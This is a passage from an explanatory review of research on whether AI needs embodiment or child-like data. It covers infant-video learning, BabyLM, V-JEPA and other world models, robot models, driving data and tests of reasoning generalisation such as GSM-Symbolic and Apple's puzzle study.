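Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, repeated the study with all three children, using software to transcribe the speech. On a harder test with 41 categories, the networks scored 51%, 49% and 43%. The lowest-scoring network was trained on data from a child whose parents often talked about things that weren't in view. On photographs of objects against a plain white background, the networks scored between 28% and 37%, so what they had learned generalised only a little. By contrast, a two-year-old who knows the word "ball" can usually recognise a ball in a picture book.

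The follow-up also provides some evidence that more video from the same home is largely redundant. With automatic transcripts, the network scored 56.9% when trained on the original videos and 63.2% when Vong and Lake used all the video from the same child, about 3.5 times as much data. However, CLIP's score suggests that some of the pictures were too ambiguous to leave much room for improvement.

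### What infants' video teaches about seeing

In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (Orhan and Lake, 2023), the networks learned from SAYCam's pictures without any words. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on top of each network and tested it on nine tasks, such as recognising objects and places. For comparison, they trained the same network design on other collections. The table gives the average scores relative to the network trained on all of ImageNet.

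| Training data | Relative score |
|---|---|
| All of ImageNet, about 1.3 million photographs | 100% |
| Varied YouTube clips, 200 hours | 74.5% |
| All three children, 472 hours | 70.2% |
| One child, 194 hours | 69.7% |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 69.7% |
| Adults' head cameras, 200 hours | 65.6% |
| No training | 18.6% |

The three children's video totals only about 40 days of waking life, so 70% is an impressive result. But the child's view gave little advantage. Networks trained on adults' recordings did nearly as well, and those trained on YouTube clips did better. The networks trained on children's video also separated objects from their backgrounds less cleanly than the one trained on ImageNet.

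Video from a baby's first months may be especially useful for training. SAYCam starts at six months, but Sheybani, Hansaria and colleagues, in *Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos* (2023), had recordings from infants as young as two months. They trained networks on about 40 hours of video from each of three age groups, and on video from adults for comparison, using the same number of samples from each. The network trained only on video from two- to four-month-olds did best on all three sets of test videos. When networks trained on all three age groups, starting with the youngest infants also worked better than starting with the oldest or mixing the ages. Sheybani and colleagues attribute this to the slow, simple scenes in front of a baby who can't yet move around.

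If slowness and simplicity explain the benefit, developers could produce it by editing ordinary video. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried something similar. They trained networks on video that went from blurred to sharp and from grey to colour, as an infant's vision does, and report that this made the networks' vision more robust.

The order of a child's experiences doesn't always matter when training a model. For *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 132 hours of video from one child aged 9 to 30 months, going through the clips once in order of age. It did about as well as a network trained on the same video in random order. This child was already past the stage that helped most in the study by Sheybani and colleagues, so the two results are compatible. The ordered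 network also kept what it learned early on, although the researchers shuffled clips within periods of up to a day.

### Testing expectations about objects

Babies can't say what they expect, so psychologists test whether they look longer at events that should surprise them. This is called the violation-of-expectation method. In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back towards a box and hid it. The infants looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the space where the box stood, which suggests that they expected the hidden box to still be there.

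Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind applied it to a network called PLATO in 2022. PLATO watched computer-generated videos and predicted each next frame. In place of looking time, the researchers measured its total prediction error over a video,

$$S = \sum_t \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2$$

where $x_t$ is what happened at time $t$ and $\hat{x}_t$ is what PLATO predicted. They showed it closely matched pairs of possible and impossible events, and counted an answer as right if $S$ was larger for the impossible one. The pairs tested whether objects continue to exist when hidden, move along unbroken paths, stay solid, keep their properties, and keep their direction unless something pushes them.

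PLATO did better than chance on all five, and the effects appeared after training on only 28 hours of video. Similar networks that represented each scene as a whole, without separate objects, did little better than chance. But PLATO received every frame already divided into objects, with each object tracked from frame to frame, which infants have to work out for themselves. The experiment suggests that a sense of separate objects makes physics much easier to learn, but it doesn't explain where that sense comes from.

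Aw and colleagues trained a network, BabyZWM, to pick out objects in children's video without giving it the objects' outlines. The training video came from BabyView, a newer collection that *The BabyView dataset* (Long, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) introduced, and ran to 868 hours, or about three months of waking life. The network receives one complete frame and 10% of another from a fraction of a second later, and has to fill in the rest of the second frame. To do this, it must use the first frame for what things look like and the few visible patches of the second for how they moved.

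The researchers could then find an object by shifting one small patch of it and asking the network to predict the new frame. Whatever moved with the patch belonged to the same object. Using procedures like this, BabyZWM performed nearly as well as specialised systems trained on human labels. It judged which of two points was further away with more than 90% accuracy, ahead of older vision-language models such as GPT-4o. Performance dropped substantially when the researchers spread the visible patches evenly over both frames.

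BabyZWM was right nearly every time in a test of predicting what happens when a hand pushes, lifts or separates things. The standard was lenient, because a prediction counted as right if it was closer to the real outcome than the unchanged starting picture was. Meta's V-JEPA 2, trained on a much larger set of videos, also did well, but the same design did worse when Aw and colleagues trained it on the children's recordings. The test covered only a fraction of a second and left out hidden objects, which PLATO's tests included.

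BabyZWM therefore weakens the case that vision needs internet-sized data. However, people wrote the procedures that extract objects and depth from its predictions. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution may have given children similar procedures, compact enough to pass through Zador's bottleneck. In their view, a child would inherit ways to learn and to use what it has learned, but little knowledge of particular things.

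### The BabyLM challenge

Since 2023 a yearly competition called BabyLM has invited researchers to train language models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. The words come partly from conversations with children and partly from film subtitles, children's books and simple Wikipedia articles, though entrants can use their own texts instead. Since 2025 entrants have generally been limited to ten passes through the data.

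The usual test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Individual people agree with the expected answer about 90% of the time. Bazin and colleagues report that the best entry scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% on 100 million. The second score is close to the human figure, but the model had trained on each text several times, and a third of its data came from Cosmopedia, a collection of texts written by a much larger language model.

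The models do much worse on the constructions that linguists find most interesting. To turn "The man who is tall is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front. Moving the first one gives "Is the man who tall is happy?", a mistake that children rarely make even though they seldom hear sentences that would rule it out. Noam Chomsky argued from such cases that children must have innate knowledge of grammar. Small models scored barely above chance on tests of question formation, whether they were trained on 10 million or 50 million words. On a broader set of such constructions, a model trained on 10 million words scored 65%.

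Bazin and colleagues conclude that LLMs have not refuted Chomsky's argument, since the ones that master grammar have learned from far more words than any child hears. They also say the failures don't prove him right. A better learning method without built-in grammar might succeed, and the competition has tried only a few designs.

Making training data more like a child's experience has helped less than one might expect. Bazin and colleagues found no consistent benefit from training on speech addressed to children, and arranging texts by hand from simple to complex has not reliably helped either. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) report that no competition entry trained on both images and words beat the organisers' baselines. Models that learned partly by interacting with a larger model did no better than the leading text-only models.

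These results support the view that current networks learn grammar less efficiently than children do. Larger models have overcome the same weakness with more text, so the results don't show that the networks will hit a ceiling. The inefficiency matters most where data are scarce, such as in a new job with few written records. It also counts directly against LLMs if intelligence means efficiency in acquiring skill, as Chollet defines it.

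### Data without the child's actions

Nearly all these experiments give a network data recorded from a child, but not the child's ability to act. They test whether the data are rich enough to learn from, but not whether a learner needs a body. A network trained on head-camera video is like the riding kitten in Held and Hein's experiment, since someone else's movements determine everything it sees.

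The recordings do preserve some effects of the child's choices, so a network can benefit from the child's exploration without exploring anything itself. Sheybani and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Sven Bambach and colleagues, in which networks learned to classify objects better from toddlers' cameras than from adults' cameras in the same room. Toddlers bring things close to their faces, so an object fills more of the picture and appears from more angles. *Toddlers’ Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2024) reports a similar benefit from where toddlers look during play.

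Orhan and Lake point out that their results are hard to interpret because their networks could not choose what to look at. The networks might have learned more if they could, but the child had already made some of those choices for them. Aw and colleagues replaced actions with small changes to the picture, such as moving one patch. They suggest that a future system could learn to choose these changes itself, and that researchers could then compare its choices with children's recorded hand and head movements.

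A direct test would apply the design of the kitten experiment to machines. Researchers would let one network control a camera or a robot, and train an identical network on the resulting recordings. Both would receive the same images, so if the first network learned more, its control of the camera or robot would have to be the reason.

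## Robots and world models as tests of whether intelligence needs a body

Robots receive the results of their own movements, unlike networks trained on recordings, so they offer a more direct test of whether intelligence needs a body. The claim that it does has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, no system can reach general intelligence without a body, however much recorded data it learns from. If this is true, LLMs can't reach AGI on their own. In the weak version, acting in the world is a useful source of training, but other sources might replace it. This implies only that some abilities will be slower or more expensive to develop without robots.

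### Why movement is harder to automate than reasoning

Brooks argued for something close to the strong claim in his 1991 paper *Intelligence without representation*. He pointed out that evolution took about three billion years to get from single cells to fish and insects, while great apes appeared less than 20 million years ago and writing only about 5,000 years ago. He inferred that sensing and moving are the hard part of intelligence, and that language and reasoning are fairly simple once a creature can sense and move. His robots had no central model of their surroundings. One layer of simple circuits kept a robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and a third made it head for distant places. One robot, Herbert, roamed the offices at MIT and took empty soda cans from people's desks.

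In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar observation, now called Moravec's paradox. Computers could play checkers as well as adults, but it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. LeCun uses the paradox to argue against LLMs, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

But the paradox is about which abilities are hard to automate, and it doesn't show that reasoning depends on movement. If anything, it counts against the strong claim, because machines could pass law exams before they could clear a table, the reverse of the order Brooks recommended. A defender of Brooks can reply that LLMs learned from text written by people with bodies, and so gained the results of bodily experience indirectly. That may be true, but it would mean that a system can get those results without a body of its own.

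A 2021 simulation at Stanford gives better evidence that bodies affect learning. For *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution*, Agrim Gupta and colleagues created simulated animals with jointed limbs, each of which learned to move from scratch by reinforcement learning. The best animal in each group of four then had a child, which inherited a slightly altered version of its parent's body but nothing its parent had learned. Later generations took less time to learn to move. Animals whose bodies had evolved on hilly ground, with a box to push, also learned new tasks better than animals whose bodies had evolved on flat ground.

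A suitable body therefore reduced how much the animal had to learn. But all the tasks were physical, such as climbing and pushing, so the simulation provides little evidence about whether a body helps with algebra. The animals' bodies were also simulated, so even if a system needs a body, it might not need a physical one.

### How a joint embedding predictive architecture works

LeCun agrees with Brooks that machines need to learn about the physical world, where he calls language systems "completely helpless", as Fortune (2026) reports. His solution is nearly the opposite, though. Brooks thought a robot should use the world as its own model, while LeCun wants to give it a world model, meaning an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to the robot's actions. His design for this, which he proposed in 2022, is the joint embedding predictive architecture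 (JEPA). The version for video, V-JEPA, trains as follows:

1. The program cuts a video into small patches and hides some of them.
2. A network called the encoder, $E$, turns the visible patches, $x$, into lists of numbers that describe them.
3. A second encoder, $\bar{E}$, describes the complete video, $y$. Its weights are a running average of the first encoder's weights.
4. A network called the predictor, $P$, receives the description of the visible patches and the positions $m$ of the hidden ones. It predicts how $\bar{E}$ describes the hidden patches.
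5. Training adjusts $E$ and $P$ to reduce the difference between the predicted and actual descriptions:

$$L = \lVert P(m, E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \rVert_1$$

An LLM predicts the next token, and a pixel-based video model predicts the colours of missing pixels. An LLM can handle uncertainty by spreading probability over a fixed list of tokens, but there are far too many possible next video frames to list. A JEPA predicts only a description of the missing content, and it learns what to include in that description. If it can't predict how each leaf on a tree will move, it can leave out the leaves and keep the path of a ball.

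This freedom can lead to collapse, in which the encoders give every video the same description, so the predictor is always right but the network has learned nothing. V-JEPA avoids this by not adjusting $\bar{E}$ directly, so that it changes only slowly. A less obvious drawback is that the encoder may discard details before anyone knows whether the system's task will require them.

### What V-JEPA learned by watching

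In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA much as DeepMind had tested PLATO, by comparing its prediction errors on physically possible and impossible videos. Unlike PLATO, V-JEPA received no information about which parts of each video were objects.

V-JEPA chose correctly 98% of the time on the IntPhys test, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. Guessing would score 50% on each. A model that predicts pixels and two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did little better than an untrained network. V-JEPA did well on whether hidden objects continue to exist, but it did not significantly outperform untrained networks on collisions or on whether objects are solid. A version trained on only 128 hours of video beat chance.

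The comparison with the language models is weaker than it looks. Garrido and colleagues couldn't measure surprise in those models, so they asked them in words which video was impossible. A model might detect that something is wrong and still give the wrong answer. Both language models also date from 2024. V-JEPA's 98% has not carried over to harder tests. In 2025 researchers at Meta released IntPhys 2, which has more complex scenes. Most of the models they tested scored near chance, while people were almost always right. These failures lend some support to the suggestion in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) that watching may not be enough.

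*WorldBench* (2026) found that several video-generating models, including Nvidia's Cosmos, produced motion that looked realistic but had the wrong values for physical quantities. For example, a ball might follow a convincing arc without accelerating downwards at 9.8 metres per second squared.

V-JEPA never moved anything, so anything it learned about physics came from video. This is some evidence against the strong claim that intelligence needs a body, since intuitive physics is one of the abilities for which a body should matter most.

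### From a million hours of video to a robot arm

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a larger version on more than a million hours of internet video. This taught the network how scenes change, but not how a robot's movements would change them. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video and records of the gripper's movements.

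To use the system, a person gives it a picture of the goal. The system looks for the actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$ whose predicted result is closest to the description of that picture:

$$\min_{a_1, \dots, a_T} \lVert P(a_1, \dots, a_T;\, s, z) - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert_1$$

Here $s$ is the gripper's position and $z$ describes the current camera image. The program tries hundreds of random candidate plans, draws new ones close to the best, and repeats this ten times. The robot carries out the first action of the resulting plan, takes a new camera image, and plans again.

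Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded robot movements. Each figure in the table comes from 20 attempts.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Carry a cup | 15% | 75% |
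| Carry a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and put it down elsewhere | 10% | 65% |

The researchers also used Cosmos, a video-generation model, to plan a robot's actions, and the robot failed all 20 attempts to pick up and place an object. Planning each action took four minutes with Cosmos and 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2.

These are good results for 62 hours of robot data, but the researchers gave the system a lot of help. They supplied pictures of the intermediate steps for the last two tasks in the table, and they tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. Octo was a weak baseline, with about 93 million parameters and no large language model, so the comparison doesn't show that V-JEPA 2 would beat robots built from LLMs.

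The experiment supports the weak claim, because V-JEPA 2 could not plan until it had learned the effects of a robot's actions. But people had chosen those actions by operating the arm remotely, so the model learned to act from recordings, much as an LLM learns to write from text people have written.

### What AMI Labs has shown

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 to develop world models. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said it would start with fundamental research and not release a product within three months, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. In June, Tech Times reported that the company had about a dozen staff and no product. In September, its head of world models, Michael Rabbat, said it was still in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping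 a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. Outsiders therefore have to judge the approach mainly by work from Meta and universities, including two preprints from May 2026 that LeCun co-wrote as a professor at New York University.

The first is about theory. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, asked when a JEPA is guaranteed to recover the quantities behind what it sees, such as an object's position and speed. They studied LeJEPA, which avoids collapse by making its descriptions follow a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. Training also makes the descriptions of two successive views as similar as possible. Suppose the true quantities follow bell curves too, and that each has a correlation $\rho$ between one view and the next. The correlation between successive values of any one number in the description is then

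$$w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \dots \leq \rho$$

where $w_1$ is the share of its variation that depends on the true quantities in a straight-line way, $w_2$ the share that depends on their squares and products, and so on. The shares add up to 1. Since $\rho$ is less than 1, any distortion lowers the correlation, and the best possible network has $w_1 = 1$. Its description then matches the true quantities except for a rotation.

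Klindt and colleagues also proved that, within the class of worlds they studied, the guarantee holds only for bell curves. They illustrated this with a simulated two-joint arm. The network recovered the joint angles with an $R^2$ of 0.95 when they were sampled from bell curves, but the $R^2$ never exceeded 0.5 when the angles came from the arm's movements towards goals. Random movement was better training than purposeful movement, as it was for the networks that learned Manhattan's streets from taxi routes.

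The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. *DSReg* (2026) points out that a rotation can leave each number in the description as a mixture of several real quantities. And the theorem covers the state of the world, not the effects of actions, which a robot also needs to learn.

The second preprint is less encouraging for LeCun. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) built a set of simulated tests and tried several world models on Push-T, which involves pushing a T-shaped block into position. LeWorldModel, a small JEPA, succeeded in 51% of trials with the normal appearance. Success fell to 12% when the researchers changed the pusher's colour and to 6% when they changed the background colour, though neither change affects the physics of pushing a block. Another JEPA had similar trouble with colours, but changing the pusher's shape didn't lower its success rate.

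*CF-JEPA* (2026) starts from LeWorldModel and adds a training step in which the network must infer which action led from one state to the next. This should help it separate what the robot controls from what is merely in view, a benefit that only data with actions can provide. *La-JEPA* (2026) reports that its compact JEPA systems beat larger models, including one with 10.4 billion parameters, on simulated robot tasks. One of the compact systems succeeded 95% of the time on 20 tasks in plain scenes, but only 57% when the scenes varied at random.

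There are also other kinds of world model besides LeCun's. *Atlas* (2026), from World Labs, the company founded by the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, is a transformer that generates images, video and 3D scenes. World Labs says that Atlas improves with more computing power and expects this to continue. If generated worlds prove good enough for training robots, LeCun could be right about world models but wrong that they must avoid predicting pixels.

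### Robots built from language models

Many robot developers have instead extended the current approach. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction, and outputs a robot's movements. Google DeepMind built an early example, RT-2 (2023), from a model trained on images and text from the web. The developers divided each part of a movement, such as the distance to move left or right, into 256 steps and wrote the movement as a short string of tokens. The model could then learn to produce movements the same way it produced sentences.

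Web pretraining helped RT-2 a lot with objects, backgrounds and rooms that were not in its robot data. In these tests, RT-2 succeeded about 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor, RT-1. A 5-billion-parameter version that started from random weights and learned only from robot data succeeded about 9% of the time, while the same design with web pretraining reached 44%. When asked for something that could serve as a hammer, RT-2 picked up a rock. But it learned no new movements from the web. It could apply the skills it had learned from robot data to new objects.

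In 2025, Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, introduced π0.5, a model that controlled robots as they cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The developers had about 400 hours of data from mobile robots doing housework, but 97.6% of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources, including other robots and the web. When the developers left out the web data, the robot got worse mainly at handling unfamiliar kinds of object. With training data from about 100 homes, π0.5 did about as well in a new home as a version trained on data from that home. It still had trouble with some things, such as unfamiliar drawer handles.

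Later in 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 split the work between two models. One reasons about the task and can search the web, for example to find the local recycling rules, and the other turns each step into movements. Some skills learned on one type of robot also worked on another with a different body. This would be surprising if intelligence depended closely on a particular body.

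These results count against the replacement claim, that developers must abandon the current approach, because models trained on recorded text and images were a useful starting point for learning physical skills. The results also weaken LeCun's description of language systems as helpless in the physical world, at least for systems that have been trained on some robot data.

But VLAs are brittle too. In a 2025 test called LIBERO-Plus, models that had succeeded about 95% of the time on simulated tasks fell below 30% in some cases when conditions such as the camera angle or the robot's starting position changed. Brooks argued in an essay that year, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, that video doesn't capture what the roughly 17,000 touch receptors in a human hand sense. If he is right, more video will not teach a robot to handle a slippery glass, and developers will need to collect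 data on touch and force.

### Whether robots improve with more data

LLMs improve with data in a regular way, described by scaling laws. A robot version might be

$$\text{error} = a N^{-b}$$

where $N$ is the number of different places in the training data, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. If $b$ were 0.5, training in four times as many places would halve the error.

Fanqi Lin and colleagues, mostly at Tsinghua University, found a similar pattern in 2024 after more than 15,000 trials with real robots. The robots' ability to cope with new places and objects improved roughly as a power of the number of places and objects in training, but extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. Four people collected enough data in one afternoon for robots to succeed about 90% of the time at each of two tasks in new places. However, the tasks were simple (pouring water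 and positioning a computer mouse), and each needed its own training.

In November 2025 the company Generalist AI reported scaling laws for GEN-0, a general robot model trained on 270,000 hours of real manipulation data, about 17 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. Larger models kept improving with more data, while the smallest ones stopped improving. These are the company's own results, and some of the evidence measures only how accurately the models predict the next movement. Better prediction does not necessarily mean that a robot completes more tasks.

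More data doesn't always help much. Going from 2 million to 22 million videos raised V-JEPA 2's average score on six recognition tasks by only one point, though the scores were already above 80%. Training *La-JEPA* on 50 tasks instead of 20 lowered its success rate on those 20, in varied scenes, from 57% to 50%.

Nobody has a supply of robot data comparable to the text on the internet, so even if a scaling law holds for robots, collecting enough data to take advantage of it could be too expensive. In December 2025, however, Physical Intelligence reported that its models began to learn from video of human hands once their robot training was varied enough. If that continues, video of people could replace much of the data that would otherwise have to come from robots.

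### Learning to drive

Driving is a useful comparison because people and machines do the same job on the same roads. According to Transformer, a learner in Florida needs 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence, while Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles, plus billions more in simulation. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the learner would drive 1,500 miles. Waymo's cars have driven about 130,000 times as far, not counting simulation.

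A 16-year-old learner, however, has already been awake for about 90,000 hours, and in that time has learned how objects move, what pedestrians are likely to do, and what signs mean. Waymo's 200 million miles would take about 6.7 million hours at the same speed. If all the teenager's waking life counts as training, the ratio of Waymo's hours to the teenager's falls from 130,000 to about 75. A fair ratio lies between these figures, since most of those waking hours had little to do with traffic but some taught skills used in driving.

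Waymo also did not need most of its miles to learn to drive. It opened a service without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix in 2020, the year it announced that its cars had driven 20 million miles. The cars drove many of the later miles simply to carry passengers. Other miles helped to show that the cars were safe, which takes far more driving than learning does. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate was no higher than human drivers'.

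Teenage drivers and self-driving cars also don't reach the same standard of safety. American drivers aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers. According to Waymo's own figures, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas, over 127 million miles up to September 2025. The cars also have laser sensors and detailed maps.

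After all these corrections, people still seem to need much less practice. A new driver can go to an unfamiliar town without waiting for anyone to map it. Having a body can't explain the difference, because a Waymo car has one too. It has moved through the world and sensed the results for longer than any person could, and it still learns slowly. The new driver's advantage must come from earlier knowledge, a better way of learning, or both. Some of that knowledge may have come from moving around as a child, though people who have never walked can learn to drive with hand controls.

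### Which version of the claim the robots support

If abstract thought grows out of bodily experience, as the strong claim holds, then training on physical action should make a model better at tasks that aren't physical, or at least remove some limit on them. The robot results mostly show the reverse, that training on text and images improves movement. Google's PaLM-E (2023), an LLM further trained on images and robot tasks, is one of the few cases where researchers measured the effect on language. Its smallest version lost 87% of its performance at generating language, and its largest lost about 4%. This is weak evidence, because robot tasks were a small part of the training and the developers weren't trying to improve reasoning. A model trained on years of varied physical experience might turn out differently. The strong claim therefore remains possible, but the robot results give little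 reason to believe it.

The weak claim has much better support. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence described π\*0.6, a robot-control model that learned first from demonstrations and then from its own attempts, with people correcting some of its mistakes. Training on demonstrations alone had left errors that appeared only when the robot attempted the tasks itself. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, practice more than doubled the number of tasks the robot finished per hour and roughly halved its failures.

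However, reinforcement learning on software tasks also lets a model learn from its own actions without a body, and it costs far less than running robots. Physical action is harder to replace for skills that depend on touch, force and materials, because simulators model these inaccurately and people's descriptions leave out most of the important details.

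## Experiments on generalisation and on learning after training

A model that solves a problem may have worked out the answer, or it may have reproduced the solution to a similar problem in its training data. If current models mostly reproduce solutions, they will fail wherever the world differs from their data, which would support the insufficiency claim. Researchers test for this by changing problems in ways that should not matter to anyone who understands them. Other experiments test whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities, and whether a model can keep learning after release.

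### School arithmetic with changed details

For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), mostly at Apple, adapted problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of about 8,800 school arithmetic problems. They turned 100 of these problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. They also made harder versions with one or two extra conditions, and versions with a statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one of these, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are slightly smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

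The table gives the accuracy of four of the 25 models. GPT-4o and o1-preview were among the best models of 2024, and the other two are small models that anyone can download.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 81% | 38% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79% | 42% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 88% | 63% |
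| o1-preview | 96% | 93% | 94% | 77% |

New names and numbers made little difference to the best models, and even for small models the drop can be hard to distinguish from chance. Phi-3-mini's scores on the 50 sets of variants had a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, and its score on the original problems was only about 1.5 standard deviations above its average on the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that 21 of the 25 models did better on the originals, perhaps because those problems were in their training data. But every model answered the same 100 originals, so nearly all of them would also have done better if those problems were slightly easier than the variants.

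The original questions were probably slightly easier than the variants. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) found that the variants tend to contain larger whole numbers. In its reanalysis, the drop in accuracy was statistically significant for only 8 of 20 models, and the larger numbers explained some or all of the drop in several cases. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their result is not significant under a test that other researchers prefer.

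The irrelevant statements lowered GPT-4o's score by about 32 points, a drop that chance can't explain. But some of these questions are easy to misread. In one, a customer buys 10 loaves at $9 and 10 muffins at $3, and plans to donate 3 loaves and 2 muffins. The question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins. The expected answer is $60, but the o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. A person might do the same, assuming the donation was mentioned for a reason. Researchers would need to give people the same questions to find out how much of the drop is peculiar to models. OpenAI's o1-preview, which was trained to reason at length, lost only half as many points as GPT-4o.

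Mirzadeh and colleagues found the clearest sign of pattern matching in a small model, Phi-3.5. They trained it further on 10,000 problems, each with one extra condition. It became slightly better at such problems but worse at those with two extra conditions, so it had not learned a method that carried over to them.

### Apple's puzzles of rising difficulty

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, another Apple team (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models that write long reasoning before they answer. They used four puzzles that they could enlarge step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi. In the others, the models had to swap two rows of checkers, rearrange stacks of blocks, and take pairs of actors and agents across a river without leaving any actor with a rival's agent unless the actor's own agent was there. The team mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode,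 and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3.

On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, all the models failed almost every time. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving Claude and DeepSeek the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle did not help.

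Success also depended on the type of puzzle. Claude almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed to get three pairs across the river, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few examples. Gary Marcus wrote in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM) that the results supported his long-held view that neural networks do not reason reliably outside their training data.

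Alex Lawsen replied within days with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a comment that Claude Opus largely wrote. It made three main objections. First, the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so the models had received zeros on unsolvable puzzles. Second, large Tower of Hanoi puzzles need more moves than a model has room to write. Third, when Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disc version, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

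The objection about impossible puzzles was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues now report only river puzzles with fewer than six pairs. It doesn't affect their main result, because the models were already failing at three pairs. The objection about room is weaker. At Lawsen's own estimate of 10 tokens per move, a solution for $N$ discs needs about

$$10\,(2^N - 1)$$

tokens. Twelve discs need about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the limit of 64,000, and 13 discs need about 82,000, which does not. But the models began to fail at seven or eight discs, which need at most 2,550. Lawsen answers that models sometimes stop early on purpose, and cites one that wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. That can't explain most of the failures, since with eight discs the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. A retest on similar models, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning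 of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), found that none of them ran out of room.

Compounding errors don't fully explain the failures either. A model that averaged one wrong move in 40 would solve the five-disc puzzle only about 46% of the time. Claude solved it almost every time, so it must have made more errors per move on the larger puzzle.

Asking for a program tests something else, because the program is in many textbooks and a model can write it from memory. Shojaee and colleagues compare this to a student using software in an exam on integration. However, the program would be enough for someone who only needed the discs moved. The experiment therefore shows that these models could not reliably carry out a known method over hundreds of steps in text, which matters most for tasks that a program cannot do. *LEAD* (2026) uses two of the same puzzles to locate this weakness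 more precisely. It supplies the best strategy and asks for the position after every move, which separates badly chosen moves from mistakes about where the pieces are.

### Failures that newer models overcame

The models in Apple's puzzle study are now more than a year old, and tests on other puzzles suggest that such results can quickly go out of date. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested models on 149 well-known logic puzzles, altered so that the familiar solution is wrong. GPT-4o solved 30% and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 60%. GPT-4o solved only three puzzles that o3 did not.

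A larger change came in 2026. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that in April, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of 200 very hard Sudokus, none of 200 mazes, and none of 200 puzzles of a Sudoku-like type called Snowflake. In October, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol solved hard Snowflake puzzles almost every time, in under a minute. The April puzzles came from an earlier version of the generator, so the comparison isn't exact. The newer models still made mistakes in the mazes. The task was to find the shortest path, and in 14 to 21 of the 50 mazes, depending on the model, they reached the goal by a longer one.

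A failure in one generation of models is weak evidence against the current approach. Researchers look for tasks that current models can't do, so they will keep publishing failures however fast models improve. A failure may also come from a model's size, its training or the wording of the question, which developers can change without a new approach. The evidence is stronger when an ability stays flat over several generations while other scores rise, or when a proof explains the failure, as with the limit on what a transformer can compute in one pass.

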